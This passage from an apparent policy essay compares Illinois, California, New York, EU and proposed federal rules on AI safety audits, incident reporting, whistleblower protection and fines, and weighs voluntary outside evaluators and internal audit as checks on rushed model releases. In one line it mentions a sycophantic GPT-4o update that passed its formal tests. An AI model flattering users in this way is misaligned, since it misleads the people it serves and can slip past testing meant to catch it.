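The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. This assessment could show whether a safety officer can actually refuse the chief executive, which is unclear from either company's public documents. If the officer had never refused anything, or had no staff, the auditor could report it.

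A yearly audit comes too late to stop a particular release, but it may still affect one, because a tester can point out that the auditor will later read the objection and the reply. Illinois also changed its general whistleblower law to protect any employee, not just safety staff, who discloses a violation of the act in good faith.

### Europe's larger fines

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the European Union's AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules that mainly require companies to assess and disclose risks. But the EU has much stronger powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce "systemic" risks, secure the models and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine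 developers a year later.

Article 93 of the act also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. None of the three state laws gives a regulator an equivalent power. The power covers only the EU market, and the Commission would need far longer to use it than an executive needs to approve a launch. It still gives safety staff a useful argument, because withdrawing a model from the EU would cost more than testing it for another two weeks.

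EU whistleblower rules protect workers, former workers and contractors who report breaches of the AI Act, and in limited circumstances allow them to go public. On paper they are broader than California's rules, but it is doubtful that they give much help to an employee who works in San Francisco under an American contract.

The table compares the maximum fines with the two companies' revenue at their third-quarter 2026 rates, about $184 million a day for Anthropic and $109 million a day for OpenAI.

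| Law | Employees with protection | Incident reports | Maximum fine | Time to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Safety staff, and others who report violations | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Anthropic 8 minutes, OpenAI 13 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No special protection, though general state law applies | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | For $3 million, Anthropic 23 minutes, OpenAI 40 |
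| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Safety staff, and others who report violations | Emergency management agency and attorney general, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | For $3 million, Anthropic 23 minutes, OpenAI 40 |
| EU AI Act, fines since August 2026 | Workers, former workers and contractors | AI Office, without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days at either company |

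The state fines are too small to change a release date. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 1%, each day of delay would cost about $1.8 million, more than California's maximum fine for a single violation. The fines could add up if a company broke several rules, but SB 53 doesn't define how to count a breach that lasts for weeks. In each state, only the attorney general can seek the fines, so a researcher can't sue for them.

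An EU fine could reach 3% of a year's revenue, which at the third-quarter pace would be about $2 billion for Anthropic and $1.2 billion for OpenAI. The Commission would presumably reserve a fine that large for a serious breach, but executives can't treat it as a minor cost of launching on time.

The state laws work mainly by changing who takes part in the decision. A breach of the framework involves lawyers and exposes the company to an official investigation, and executives who knowingly approved it would have to explain themselves to their directors. Many managers who would argue with a researcher about probabilities would hesitate to overrule their own lawyers in writing. This effect is plausible, but SB 53 has not delayed a release in any publicly known case.

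### What Congress might change

Congress could give safety staff broader protection. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Unlike under the California law, their protection wouldn't depend on whether an incident might kill more than 50 people. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

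Congress could also override the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that combined a three-year block on state laws governing how companies develop models with independent safety audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection (Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*). They later split it into several bills. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, would require risk plans, incident reports and review by independent verification organisations.

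According to Trahan's office, the package would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced models (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the pieces could form a single bill ready for a vote in December. If Congress passed it on that timetable, Illinois's first audit might never take place. A federal audit could be stricter than a state's, so safety staff would not necessarily lose power unless the final law blocked the state laws and dropped the requirement that companies follow their own frameworks.

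### Voluntary outside checks

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators from outside. Amodei made Anthropic's commitment in an essay on 12 September, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported. An evaluator whose career doesn't depend on the company can support a worried tester, or tell the public that executives ignored one. But a company that grants this access voluntarily can also limit it, and the evaluators will learn little if staff are afraid to talk to them. OpenAI's dismissal of its main technical contact with METR, a few weeks after Altman's pledge, probably made that fear worse, whatever the reason for it.

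METR and Redwood Research did work close to that of an embedded evaluator when they examined OpenAI's internal systems in 2026, but they had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published their findings. To help with a disputed release, an embedded evaluator would need to be able to check such fixes before launch and publish the results without the company's approval.

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed a White House accord with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The board committee provision adds little at Anthropic and OpenAI, because Anthropic already had a safety and risk committee and the OpenAI Foundation had a Safety and Security Committee. An external auditor could add more if it examines individual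 release decisions rather than only confirming that the company has procedures.

Anthropic's listing in November brought it under older, stricter rules. A listed company must regularly report to investors, who can sue if it misleads them about something important. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a manager or a federal agency. If Anthropic tells investors it completed a safety test when it hadn't, a tester who reports this may therefore have federal protection, whether or not SB 53 covers the tester's job. OpenAI's staff won't have the same protection until their company lists.

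These rules punish deception, so they don't help a researcher who objects to a reckless release that the company has described honestly. Anthropic's prospectus warned that the company might be unable to evaluate models in time, so investors would also find it harder to claim that it had misled them about a rushed test.

### Internal audit and the danger of paperwork

Companies could also reorganise. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposes in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that AI developers adopt a model common in banks. The first line is the managers and engineers who build and release a product and are responsible for its risks. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists who advise them and challenge their decisions. The third line is the internal auditors, who check whether the other two lines are doing their jobs and report to the board instead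 of the executives.

An AI company's safety team does some of the work of the first two lines of defense, since it designs safeguards and also judges whether they are good enough. It usually reports to the executives who want to release the model. Suppose the testers write that they can't rule out the model helping someone build a biological weapon, but the executives describe the risk as low in their summary for the board. An internal auditor could compare the two documents and tell the directors about the difference before the launch. That would be especially useful to Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's committee, who have other jobs and depend heavily on what the company tells them.

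In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett adds that the auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. He acknowledges that an audit function causes friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practices. The last problem is serious because even specialists disagree about what a test result means. Auditors also have no veto, and can only make sure that the directors who do understand what they are deciding. Few AI companies had adopted an internal audit function when Stelling and colleagues graded their frameworks in 2025.

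Critics of such arrangements worry that staff will follow rules instead of using their judgement. Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organisation's system of controls instead of the quality of its work, which is much harder to inspect. At an AI company, staff could spend the last week before a launch completing legally required documents instead of investigating a strange result. Executives could then treat the completed documents as permission to release the model.

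OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in its formal tests, so a legal duty to complete those tests would not have stopped the launch. Such a duty might even have made the testers' informal doubts easier to dismiss.

Cooley describes Illinois's audit as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. This partly answers the objection, because an auditor can find out whether a company did what it wrote down. But the audit tests compliance with the company's own framework, so a company that promises little can pass easily. Auditors could learn more by picking a few disputed releases and tracing each objection from the tester who raised it to the person who rejected it. The act requires them to assess internal controls in detail, which would allow this, but it doesn't require them to reconstruct any particular decision.
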